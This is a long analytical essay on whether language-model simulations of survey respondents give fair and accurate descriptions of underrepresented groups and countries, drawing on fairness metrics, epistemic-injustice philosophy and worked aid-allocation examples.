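Gallup sees potential in using agents to model hard-to-reach groups, but these are the groups for which researchers have the fewest real answers to check the agents against. Whether simulation weakens the case for a survey depends largely on whether the survey's funders use it to prepare, for example by testing draft questions, or treat its output as findings.

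### Groups as outsiders see them

A model can also misdescribe a group by reproducing what people outside the group think of its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants*, with 3,200 American participants and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Members of each group answered open-ended questions for themselves, and people outside the group answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B) then answered as members of the group, 100 times per question.

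The researchers used six measures of whether each model's answers were closer to those of group members or of outsiders. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for the question of what it is like to have a given identity in America, and 48 for two political questions. The table shows in how many comparisons the model's answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders.

| Identity | Life in America, out of 24 | Political questions, out of 48 |
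|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. On the political questions, the models' portrayals of women and of Generation Z were also closer to outsiders' portrayals in just over half of the comparisons. The researchers found no such effect when the models judged whether a message was offensive or reworded one more positively.

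Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to writers rarely stating their own identity, so text that mentions an identity is often by someone else. White Americans, for example, seldom mention that they are White, but other people writing about them do. The same explanation could apply to countries that outsiders write about more than residents do, though the study covered only the United States. The counts also overstate the strength of the evidence, because all six measures score the same answers.

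The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five positions on a scale. Many of the answers given as a non-binary person were complaints that others ignored the speaker's pronouns, while real participants described more complicated situations, such as using both "he" and "they". Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

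Replacing the label "Black man" with a name typical of the group, such as Darnell Pierre, usually brought answers closer to those of group members, but differences remained. Demographic labels can also lead to caricature, as when GPT-4 opened some of its answers as a Black woman with "Hey girl!" and "Hey sis". Prompts that described random people with no stated race or gender generally produced at least as wide a range of answers as demographic labels did, so a designer who only wants varied reactions to a product has little reason to use the labels.

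A wrong description of a group affects its members when someone uses it to decide what the group wants. Wang and colleagues point to a precedent outside AI, in which relatives and carers have often spoken for autistic people and argued for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves preferred accommodation and less stigma. Experiments show that models misdescribe groups, but the effect on decisions is an inference from cases like this one.

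Errors about who holds which views can mislead researchers even when the averages look right. The OECD cites a 2024 study that used real and simulated answers to estimate how people's characteristics relate to their opinions. Even in a case chosen to favour the model, 48% of these relationships differed significantly between the real and simulated answers. A ministry that relied on such a result could direct a campaign at the wrong people. The 2023 models and the model in the OECD's example are out of date, but GPT-5.4's simulated Singaporeans also varied far less than real ones.

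### Whether replacing people's answers wrongs them

Some philosophers argue that ignoring what people know is an injustice in itself, apart from any material loss. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) describes the wrong done when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Its main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man, although the evidence shows he is innocent.

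Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires prejudice. She imagines a philosopher who gives too little weight to a colleague's view on ethics because she has mistaken him for a medical researcher. The philosopher's judgement is wrong, but it is not a testimonial injustice, even if her mistake came from a careless web search.

Under Fricker's definition, a ministry that uses a bad estimate because it can't afford a survey commits no testimonial injustice. It hasn't disbelieved anyone's report, and its mistake need not involve prejudice. But residents might report that they are hungry, and officials might dismiss them because a model's estimate of hunger is low. That dismissal fits the definition if the officials would have believed the same report from a more respected group.

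*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends the idea of testimonial injustice to cases where people believe an algorithm over the group it discredits. Fricker holds that giving someone too much credibility is not normally a testimonial injustice, but the two views are compatible if excess trust in the algorithm leads people to trust the group too little. The bigger difference is that Kay and colleagues allow the prejudice to come from the model's training text, while Fricker looks for it in the listener. An unprejudiced official who trusts a biased model could therefore take part in an injustice on Kay and colleagues' view, but would only be making a mistake on Fricker's.

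Replacing a survey with a model's estimates is closer to another of Fricker's ideas, pre-emptive testimonial injustice. *Anticipatory Epistemic Injustice* (Lee, 2021) explains that this happens when nobody asks a group's members for their views because of prejudice against the group. A person left out of a random sample isn't wronged in this way, but the concern arises when officials ask no one in the group. If they would have paid to interview a more respected group that was equally expensive to reach, leaving this group out may be unjust even if the model's estimate is accurate.

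Hermeneutical injustice, Fricker's other main category, occurs when people are unfairly left without the shared concepts they need to understand or describe their own experience. Lee gives the example of women who struggled to explain what was happening to them at work and elsewhere before the term "sexual harassment" existed. Kay and colleagues apply the idea to models that lack the cultural understanding to represent a group. They describe images from Midjourney, an image generator, in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors from past centuries pose with broad modern American smiles.

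A wrong fertility rate doesn't fit this category, because everyone involved already has the concept of a birth. Simulated interviews about people's experiences come closer. A model trained only on text from before anyone had named sexual harassment would probably not have produced the idea, but women could have told an interviewer what had happened to them. Fixed-answer questionnaires have some of the same weakness, so the contrast between simulated and real interviews is clearest with open questions.

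Kay and colleagues also give the example of an experiment in which other researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, the model gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. The experiment doesn't establish that anyone was believed less as a result of this difference.

A broader complaint is that simulation treats people as mere sources of information and not as people with their own perspectives and reasons. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists such treatment as a wrong called epistemic objectification. Ordinary surveys risk this too, but respondents can refuse a question or object to its wording, while people whose writing trained a model can't object to the answers it gives on their behalf.

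### Figures that create false understanding

A plausible figure can also make people think they understand a population better than they do. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three forms of this mistake that scientists can make. They may think that predicting something accurately is the same as understanding it. They may study only the questions that AI tools can answer and think they have covered the whole subject. Or they may believe that a tool has no point of view, or can represent everyone's, when it reflects the views of its developers and training text.

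An analyst who asks a model why fertility is falling in Chad could make three mistakes. The analyst may believe that a neat explanation about schooling accounts for the figures, not think to ask about anything the model leaves out, and see the answer as more neutral than a local demographer's.

Earlier experiments that Messeri and Crockett review suggest why such answers are convincing. People tend to prefer explanations that are simple, broad and numerical, but feeling that they understand something because of such an explanation doesn't always mean they do. People also trust AI more on tasks that seem objective, harder tasks, and subjects outside their own expertise. In other studies, people overestimated their own knowledge after searching the internet for explanations or answering test questions with help from AI.

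Population estimates for little-known countries often meet these conditions because they are numerical, sound objective, and usually describe a place the user doesn't know well. But none of these experiments tested how people use population estimates, so applying their results here is an argument by analogy. Researchers could test it directly by giving officials the same estimate for either Norway or Chad, with or without decimals and an explanation, and recording how much they would spend on checking it.

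### When some estimate is better than none

Officials often have to act whether or not they have a survey. Without any information about the two regions in the earlier example, the government would probably split the money equally, and 150,000 people in need would get nothing. Even though the compressed estimates are badly wrong, using them would reduce that number by 45,000, to 105,000.

In this example, any estimate that ranks the north above the south does better than an equal split. The government doesn't even have to be sure of the ranking. If the model swapped its two estimates, 195,000 people would go without. With a probability p that the ranking is right, the expected number is

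105,000p + 195,000(1 − p)

This is below 150,000 when p is above one half. Refusing to use models until they are as accurate for Chad as for Norway would therefore do the most harm in places with no survey, which is a strong reply to the worries about misallocation.

Imperfect estimates can also help. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used machine learning on mobile phone records to choose poor people to receive cash. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken et al., 2022) found that this method wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographical methods the government had considered. A full register of households would have worked better, but Togo didn't have one. The system was not a language model, and its developers trained it on surveys of people in Togo, so its success is stronger evidence for using rough estimates in general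 than for using a chatbot's.

The argument holds only if no better source is available. If the government used an old survey that put need at 35% in the north and 15% in the south, the north would get 70% of the money and 50,000 people would go without aid, fewer than half as many as with the model's estimates. The argument also fails if the estimates are the reason no survey takes place. A new survey that found the true figures would let the government reach everyone, so if the model's estimates led officials to cancel it, 105,000 people would miss out on aid they would otherwise have received.

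Officials also need some reason to think the model ranks places like theirs correctly. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) recommends checking simulated respondents against real data on the population before using them in any decision. Taken literally, this would rule out simulating any population without a survey, but officials could check the model in similar places that have one. Checks on familiar topics are a poor substitute. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* calls simulated samples predictions, not measurements, and finds that they reproduce overall partisan opinion only on a narrow set of prominent political questions. Pollsters have published thousands of results on some of these questions, such as Americans' opinion of Donald Trump.

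A rough estimate is safer when people can correct the decision later. The government could hold back $10 million of its $50 million until local offices reported who had received nothing. If it divided the rest using the compressed estimates and then sent the reserve to the north, 64,000 people would get nothing, compared with 105,000 without a reserve. This works only if someone in the north can count the people who need help and officials believe the count.

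A rough estimate is much harder to justify when the question is what a group's life is like. Wang and colleagues accept that simulated respondents can be useful as a supplement to real ones, or when a study of real people would cost too much or distress them. They see the greatest harm where the answer depends on belonging to the group. A government may have to divide its aid budget without a survey, but it can ask blind people what being blind is like and seldom needs a simulated account.

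## Statistical criteria for fairness between regions

Even if officials can work with rough estimates, a model that is less accurate for one country than for another may be unfair. A statistical fairness criterion specifies a quantity to compare, such as the average error, and requires it to be the same for every group or as good as possible for the worst-off group. Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, sort the definitions used for large language models into four families, including performance disparities, which covers regional gaps. Meeting a criterion doesn't prove that estimates are fair. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

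### Three countries compared

Suppose a model uses short profiles of people in three countries to predict their life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The best attainable error is the lowest mean absolute error any method could reach with the same profiles. All the numbers are invented.

| Country | Mean absolute error | Best attainable error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0 |
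| C | 1.2 | 0.8 | +1.0 |

Let E be a country's mean absolute error. Equal error requires

E(A) = E(B) = E(C)

Country B fails this test because its error is 0.6 points higher than the others'. The criterion reflects the perspective of a user in B, who gets worse estimates whatever the reason. But almost all of B's error is unavoidable with these profiles.

Equal error relative to the best attainable takes account of this. If E* is the best attainable error, it requires

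E(A) / E*(A) = E(B) / E*(B) = E(C) / E*(C)

The ratios are 1.09, 1.06 and 1.50, so C now stands out. An evaluator could also subtract instead of dividing, which gives avoidable errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Subtraction is safer when the best attainable error is tiny. An error of 0.02 where 0.01 was possible has a ratio of 2, but the extra 0.01 would hardly matter to anyone.

Equal bias requires the average signed error, b, to be the same everywhere:

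b(A) = b(B) = b(C)

Country C fails again, because the model puts its people one point too high. This matters most to someone comparing countries, since

estimated difference between A and C − true difference = b(A) − b(C)

If the true averages are 6 in A and 5 in C, the model will show no difference between them.

The equal-bias criterion allows any amount of bias, provided it is the same for every region. A model that puts every country one point too high meets the criterion and ranks the countries correctly, although every figure is wrong. Equal bias also leaves the differences between estimates unchanged but changes their ratios. In the food aid example, adding ten points to both regions' estimates reduced the needier region's share of the money. Evaluators therefore need to check levels as well as differences, as *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) does when it compares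 simulated answers with European survey data.

### Noise, bias and variance

Why a group's error is high determines what would reduce it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts. For squared error,

average squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible predictions, because people with identical profiles give different answers. Bias here is the distance between the model's typical prediction for a profile and the best possible one. Chen and colleagues square this distance for each profile before averaging, so predictions that are too high for some people and too low for others don't cancel out. Variance is how much the predictions would change if developers trained the model on a different sample of the same kind of data.

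The table splits the errors in the three countries on the assumption that the errors follow a bell curve and that the bias is the same for everyone in a country.

| Country | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.90 | 0 | 0.36 | 2.26 |
| B | 4.54 | 0 | 0.55 | 5.09 |
| C | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 2.14 |

Noise makes up 89% of the error in B, so a better model would help very little there. Researchers would have to put more informative facts in the profiles. Nearly half of the error in C is bias, so they would need a model that can fit C as well as it fits the other countries, or a correction using local data. If variance were the main problem in a country, they would need more training examples from that country.

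More examples help only up to a point. Chen and colleagues describe how a group's error falls with the number of training examples, n, as

error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here α and β are constants that describe how much more data can reduce the error and how quickly, while δ is the error that remains however much similar data is added. In a test on American incomes, Chen and colleagues raised the number of training examples from 1,000 to 10,000, which cut the gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners the model missed) by 40%. Among managers, the model still missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available information may explain managers' pay better for men, in which case more detail about the jobs could help.

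A group's size in the data is a poor guide to its error rate. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up 3% of the sample and White patients made up 71%.

They also prove that if noise differs between groups, a model without new information can equalize expected error only by doing worse than the best possible model for at least one group. In the example, the errors for A and C would have to be at least 1.7 to match B's. This would be levelling down, which makes some countries worse off without helping the rest.

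This split is hard to do for a language model. Developers rarely train a large model many times on different samples, so outsiders can't observe its variance. Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures only the randomness in its answers. Noise is difficult to estimate even for small models. In the income test, one method estimated the noise for men at between 10% and 19%, while another estimated it at no more than 4%. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers usually don't have the best possible predictor to compare with.

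If two models are tested on the same people with the same profiles, both face the same noise, which cancels out when researchers compare their errors. Researchers can therefore find out which model's avoidable error increases more from Norway to Chad without knowing the best attainable error in either country.

### Choosing a benchmark

In practice, researchers replace the best attainable error with something they can measure, such as how consistently people answer the same question twice. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models given two-hour interviews reached 85% of this level on a large American survey. This benchmark doesn't depend on any model's quality, but a model given only a short profile may be unable to reach it.

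For national averages, a conventional estimate is a more useful benchmark. Wang used the average of neighbouring countries, and Simmons and Hare recommend methods that borrow information from similar groups. If a model does worse than such a benchmark, some of its error was avoidable, though a model that does better may still not have reached the lowest attainable error.

The benchmark also depends on how much real data there is. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had two models each answer as about 8,000 simulated Koreans. Kim and Cho compared the simulated people's use of eight digital services with a national survey, then corrected the estimates using part of that survey. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for groups divided by sex and age.

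| Real answers available | Best of two methods using only real answers | Gemini 3.5 Flash, corrected | K-EXAONE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| About 2,600 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

The models helped a little when a country had 80 survey answers, but the survey alone was better when it had 2,600. An error of nine points would be close to the best in this comparison for a country with 80 answers, but poor for one with 2,600.

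A weakness of the relative criterion is that its result depends on what "attainable" means. If it means attainable with existing data, the benchmark error for a country with no surveys is high, and a large error there can pass as fair. The same error fails if "attainable" means attainable with a survey that someone could pay for. Anyone who reports a relative error should state which meaning they used.

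### Presidential votes in Chile and the United States

*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro, 2025) applied equal error and relative error to real data. The researchers gave four models facts about survey respondents, such as age, education, religion and political leanings, and asked how each person had voted or what they thought about abortion. The votes were from the 2020 American presidential election and the second round of Chile's in 2021.

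The researchers used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, as a ceiling. They also scored how closely the distribution of predicted answers matched the real one, where 1 means identical. They calculated this score within each social group and averaged the scores, weighted by group size. The table shows the results for GPT-4 and for Llama-13B, which did best overall.

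| Question and model | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, Chile | Share of ceiling, US | Share of ceiling, Chile | Similarity, US | Similarity, Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, GPT-4 | 85% | 62% | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Vote, Llama-13B | 88% | 69% | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Abortion, GPT-4 | 61% | 52% | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Abortion, Llama-13B | 61% | 52% | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

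GPT-4 predicted individual votes much less accurately in Chile than in the United States, with or without the adjustment for the ceiling. But its predicted distributions were slightly closer to the real ones in Chile on both questions, although Abeliuk and colleagues write that models scored higher for the United States on both measures.

Both results can hold because individual errors can cancel out. A model that gets 38 of 100 voters wrong, 19 in each direction, still gets the totals right. A campaign using the model to choose which voters to visit would have been much worse off in Chile than in the United States, but a newspaper that wanted only the totals might not have been. The fairness of a model's estimates therefore depends partly on whether people use the individual predictions or the totals.

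#### A ceiling that may be too high

The researchers fitted the random forest to the same respondents whose answers it then predicted. A flexible method can get such answers right by memorising them. If 1,000 people chose between two answers by tossing a coin, few of them would share exactly the same age, region, schooling and religion, so a forest could learn to connect each rare combination with that person's answer. It might predict 95% of these answers correctly but only 50% of new people's, which is the highest accuracy any method can expect on coin tosses.

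This may have happened with abortion, where the forest predicted 97% of Chileans' views but only 70% of Americans'. If the true Chilean ceiling were 60%, GPT-4 would have reached 0.52 / 0.60 = 0.87 of it, the same as in the United States, and there would be no relative gap. The American ceiling may also be too high, so nobody can tell from these figures how large the relative gap is.

The result for votes is safer because the two ceilings were almost equal, at 92% and 90%. The Chilean ceiling would have to fall to about 67%, with the American one unchanged, to remove GPT-4's relative gap. A fairer test would be to fit the forest to some respondents and predict the others. That score would tend to be too low because the forest would have limited data, so reporting both scores would give a rough range for the ceiling.

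A language model can score higher than the random forest on similarity. Llama-13B's score was 1.22 times the forest's on American views of abortion. A method that picks each person's most likely answer can be accurate for individuals and still assign the majority view to too many people.

#### What the models knew about politics

Removing people's party, ideology and interest in politics from the profiles reduced Llama-13B's accuracy in predicting votes from 88% to 61% in the United States, and from 69% to 54% in Chile. The gap between the countries fell from 19 points to 7, so most of it came from this information improving accuracy more in the United States than in Chile.

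Two things could explain the model's lower accuracy for Chileans. Chileans have weaker ties to parties, so these facts may predict their votes less well, which would be noise. Or the model may interpret Chilean political labels less accurately, which would be bias. The forest's 90% accuracy suggests that the facts can predict Chilean votes well, which points to bias, but this is weak evidence because the forest was tested on respondents from its training data.

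Accuracy also varied within Chile. Llama-13B was right about 74% of young men and 51% of older women, averaged over the votes, abortion and a 2022 referendum on a new constitution. Further training on Chilean surveys raised its accuracy on the presidential vote from 69% to 71% but lowered the similarity from 0.87 to 0.75, so a developer could report an improvement or a decline depending on the measure used.

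The four models are from 2023 and far out of date. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) tested newer ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, on a 2024 survey of 1,482 Chileans. Accuracy exceeded 90% on some questions about trust in institutions but varied widely between questions. The paper didn't run the same test on Americans, so it doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed.

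### Calibration for each country and for groups within it

Calibration within each group applies the idea of calibration to the estimates themselves. For every country and every value v, it requires

average ground truth among the cases that the model estimates at v = v

For example, real satisfaction should average 7 among people in country A whom the model places at 7. In country C, where the model is one point too high for everyone, people placed at 7 would average about 6. For national figures, the criterion applies across questions instead of people. If a model estimates that 30% of Ethiopians agree with each of 50 statements, the real shares should average 30% across those statements.

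Calibration by group is stricter than having no overall bias in each country. A model with no overall bias in a country can still be miscalibrated there, for example if it places dissatisfied people too high and satisfied people too low. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration by group concerns only the scores, regardless of any decisions later based on them. It therefore suits population estimates, which often aren't tied to a single decision.

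But a model can meet this criterion by giving everyone in a country the country's average. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. The lender is right on average, but turns away the members who would have repaid. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calls this algorithmic stereotyping.

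Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, requires calibration for many groups at once, including overlapping ones. For every group S in a chosen collection and every value v, it requires

|average of (estimate − true value) among members of S whose estimate is v| ≤ α

where α is a small permitted error. Suppose half of a country's people live in cities, with an average satisfaction of 6, and half in the countryside, with an average of 4. A model that gives everyone a 5 is calibrated for the country but off by one point for both halves. It fails as soon as the collection includes rural people.

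The collection can't include every possible group, because the model would then have to be right about each individual. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit it to reasonably large groups that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as rural women over 60 with no schooling. Their algorithm looks for a group and a value where the estimates are off on average, shifts those estimates, and repeats until it finds no more. They prove that this doesn't increase the overall squared error. Multicalibration therefore avoids the main drawback of requiring equal error, which is that a developer can meet the requirement by making good estimates worse.

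However, it needs ground truth from every group. A simple bound on the number of labelled examples that is enough grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α⁶γ⁶)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 only triples the bound, but halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 64. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improve on this bound, but small groups remain the expensive ones.

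Some ways of scoring multicalibration can also hide small groups. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) defines the error as the largest total, over all groups and ranges of predictions, of

|sum of (prediction − outcome)|

If a model's predictions are 0.3 too high for each of 100 people, the total error is 30. If they are 0.01 too high for each of 10,000 people, the total error is 100. The larger group then determines the score, although its predictions are much more accurate. An evaluator concerned about underrepresented groups should divide each group's total error by its size.

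### Equal coverage

Many estimates come with a range, such as "between 4 and 8". Equal coverage requires the range to contain the true value equally often in every country:

share of ranges that contain the ground truth = 90%, for example, in each country

This differs from the coverage Grimbly measured in African languages, which was the share of questions a model could answer at a fixed error rate.

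If the model in the three-country example gives everyone a range of two points either side of its estimate, the ranges contain the true value for 82% of people in A, 62% in B and 82% in C. Country B fares worst, as it did under equal error, and the bias in C doesn't show. To reach 90% everywhere, the model would need these ranges:

| Country | Range needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| A | ±2.5 |
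| B | ±3.7 |
| C | ±2.4 |
| C, with the bias removed | ±1.8 |

Equal coverage requires a model's ranges to contain the true value equally often in each region, but the ranges can still be less useful in some regions than in others. In B, a range of 3.7 points either side of the estimate covers most of a ten-point scale, but users can at least see that they should not rely on the estimate. In C, the model can meet the criterion by widening its ranges without correcting the bias. Setting the right width also requires ground truth.

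### The worst-served group

Another approach is to choose the model that does best for whichever country it serves worst:

choose the model with the smallest value of max(E(A), E(B), E(C))

In the example, the worst-served country is B, with an error of 1.8. A second model with errors of 1.6, 1.7 and 1.6 would be better by this criterion, even though it raises the average error from 1.4 to 1.63. A third model with an error of 1.8 in all three countries would be no better by this criterion, because B's error is unchanged, but it would be better by the criterion of equal error.

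Focusing on the largest error can also misdirect effort. No model can reduce B's error below 1.7, so it can fall by only 0.1, while C's could fall by 0.4. Focusing on the largest avoidable error would make C the priority.

No study has chosen between models for different countries in this way, but Kim and Cho report the necessary figures for 14 groups of Koreans. They calculated each measure for every service and averaged the results. The figures below are in percentage points, before any correction with survey data.

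| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Flash | K-EXAONE |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the groups | 18.3 | 15.1 |
| Error for the worst-served group | 42.5 | 29.7 |
| Range from the most underestimated to the most overestimated group | 49.6 | 34.7 |

The last row measures how far each model is from equal bias. K-EXAONE, developed by a Korean company, did better on all three measures, but its 30-point error for the worst-served group is still very large.

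The group with the least accurate estimates varied by question. Gemini overestimated teenage women's use of generative AI by 71 points and underestimated the use of short videos by men in their 40s by 65 points. Its estimates generally associated digital services with young people, but its average error across all eight services was smallest for people aged 70 and over. Checking only the oldest people, on the assumption that they were worst served, would therefore have missed the groups with larger errors.

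Some of the worst results were artefacts, because the simulated teenagers were all 19, while the real ones were between 10 and 19. Without the teenage groups, the ranges fall to 39.5 and 31.2 points. Kim and Cho also caution that a range depends entirely on its two most extreme groups. When an evaluator compares more groups, it becomes more likely that one will look very bad by chance. With nearly 200 countries and a few questions each, the country that appears worst served may just have been unlucky. Testing it again on new questions would show whether the problem is real.

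### Criteria that conflict

Well-known results show that certain fairness criteria can't all hold together. They grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true, and that the conflict was unavoidable because the groups reoffended at different rates in the data (51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants).

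The result follows from one equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Share of the group who have the property, such as reoffending or needing aid |
| PPV | Share of the people flagged who really have it |
| FNR | False negative rate, the share of people with the property whom the tool misses |
| FPR | False positive rate, the share of people without it whom the tool flags |

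In the food aid example, 40% of people in the north and 10% in the south need help. Officials might use a tool to decide who gets a package. If 80% of the people it flags in each region need aid, and it misses 20% of the people who need it, the equation gives a false positive rate of 13% in the north and 2% in the south. Making these rates equal would mean changing the 80% or the 20% in at least one region.

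Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the groups have the property equally often or if prediction is perfect. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let s₁ be the average score of people who need aid and s₀ that of people who don't. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a region equals the share of people in need, p, so

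p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

which means that

s₀ = p / (1 − p) × (1 − s₁)

In the north this gives s₀ = 0.67 × (1 − s₁), and in the south s₀ = 0.11 × (1 − s₁). The same s₀ and s₁ can satisfy both equations only if s₁ is 1 and s₀ is 0, so everyone in need gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if the groups are nearly alike or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof covers any method of assigning scores, so a better algorithm can't avoid these limits.

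When fairness criteria conflict, some may be more worth meeting than others. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. But on the dry days, the first city's forecast was an 80% chance of rain, while the second's was 20%. The first city's mayor could complain about lost tourism, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry.

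### Whether the conflict affects averages

These proofs assume that each case either has a property or lacks it, that groups have it at different rates, and that a tool gives every case a score or a label. A country's fertility rate doesn't fit this description, because there is one figure per country, with no true or false positives.

An estimate that 40% of people in the north and 10% in the south need aid can be exactly right even if nobody knows which people need it. Error and bias are then zero in both regions, however different the regions are. Kleinberg and colleagues treat perfect prediction as a special case. It is unrealistic for individuals, but a good survey comes close to it for averages. A developer therefore can't cite these theorems to excuse a model that estimates averages well for Norway and badly for Chad.

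The theorems apply again when someone turns estimates into labels. If officials use simulated answers to decide which individuals need help, each person is a case, as in the court dispute. If a donor funds every country where a model estimates that hunger exceeds 30%, each country is a case. Suppose hunger really exceeds 30% in half the countries on one continent and a tenth of those on another. Unless the labels are perfect, the donor can't make a "hungry" label equally likely to be correct on both continents and also have the same false positive and false negative rates on both.

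For averages, the criteria conflict for a different reason, which is that the lowest attainable error differs between countries. Two countries can have both equal errors and equal ratios of error to lowest attainable error only if their lowest attainable errors are the same or all their errors are zero. In the three-country example, a model that did as well as possible would have errors of 1.1, 1.7 and 0.8. It would fail only the criterion of equal error, and no other model could do better for country B. It would have no bias, and in every country it could be calibrated and give ranges that contain the true value as often as stated.

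## When a regional gap in accuracy is unfair

A test can show that a model's errors are larger for Chad than for Norway, but it can't show that the difference is unfair. That takes moral premises as well. The most natural argument has three:

1. People have a claim to an accurate description when the description affects them.
2. A regional gap gives people in some places worse descriptions than people elsewhere.
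3. The difference is avoidable, or it follows from earlier disadvantage.

Together these are meant to show that the gap is unfair, but each of them needs qualifying.

### Whether anyone has a claim to accuracy

An obvious objection is that a poor estimate is inaccurate without being unfair. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high in cold weather doesn't wrong anybody, and a model's error about Chad may be the same kind of defect.

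However, people are responsible for how they make and use their tools. If a council knows the thermometer is faulty and still uses it to decide which homes need heating, the people in the coldest homes have a complaint against the council. Chadians would have a similar complaint against an aid agency that relied on an estimate it had good reason to distrust. On this view, the wrong is in the decision, so an inaccurate estimate doesn't wrong anyone unless someone acts on it.

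Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, go further and argue that predictions can be unjust regardless of any decision based on them. In an unjust society, people who design sensors, censuses and medical studies tend to treat the better-off as the normal case. Their tools then work worse for everyone else, which helps the injustice persist. Lazar and Stone propose that a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones.

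Suppose a developer could make a change that reduces a model's error for Chad by 3 points but increases its error for Norway by 0.5 points. A model without this change would probably fail the test, but it would probably pass if the change added 20 points of error for Norway. The test doesn't require equal accuracy, and a developer can't pass it just by making the estimates for Norway worse.

Lazar and Stone's argument depends on the empirical premise that worse performance helps to sustain injustice, which is plausible for their example of exam-monitoring software that works less well for people with darker skin. It is harder to establish for population estimates, because nobody has yet shown that a language model's errors have sent aid to the wrong place. It is also too strong to say that people are owed accurate estimates if no survey exists, since nobody could meet that obligation. It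 is easier to defend the view that they are owed reasonable care. People who produce or use a description that may affect others should check it as far as they reasonably can, and shouldn't present it as more reliable than it is.

This claim is about the error for Chad, not the gap between Chad and Norway. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) distinguishes non-comparative justice, which depends only on how someone is treated, from comparative justice, which also depends on how others are treated. If a developer were equally careless about both countries, there would be no gap, but Chadians would still have the same non-comparative complaint.

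The gap still matters, partly because good estimates for Norway show what a method can do with enough data and testing. It can also support a complaint of unequal treatment, because fairness may require someone who provides a benefit to some people to provide it to all. For example, a company that sells the same product everywhere but tests it only on rich countries treats its other customers worse.

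### Avoidable gaps and inherited ones

A measured gap in accuracy can come partly from weak surveys or widely varying answers. Showing that the gap is real does not settle whether someone can avoid it or whether it follows from earlier disadvantage.

Parfit quotes John Rawls's view that if a situation is unalterable, "the question of justice does not arise". In the earlier three-country example, nearly all of the error for country B was unavoidable with the available profiles, so on this view the developer did B no injustice. However, a government might have avoided the error by paying for a more informative survey.

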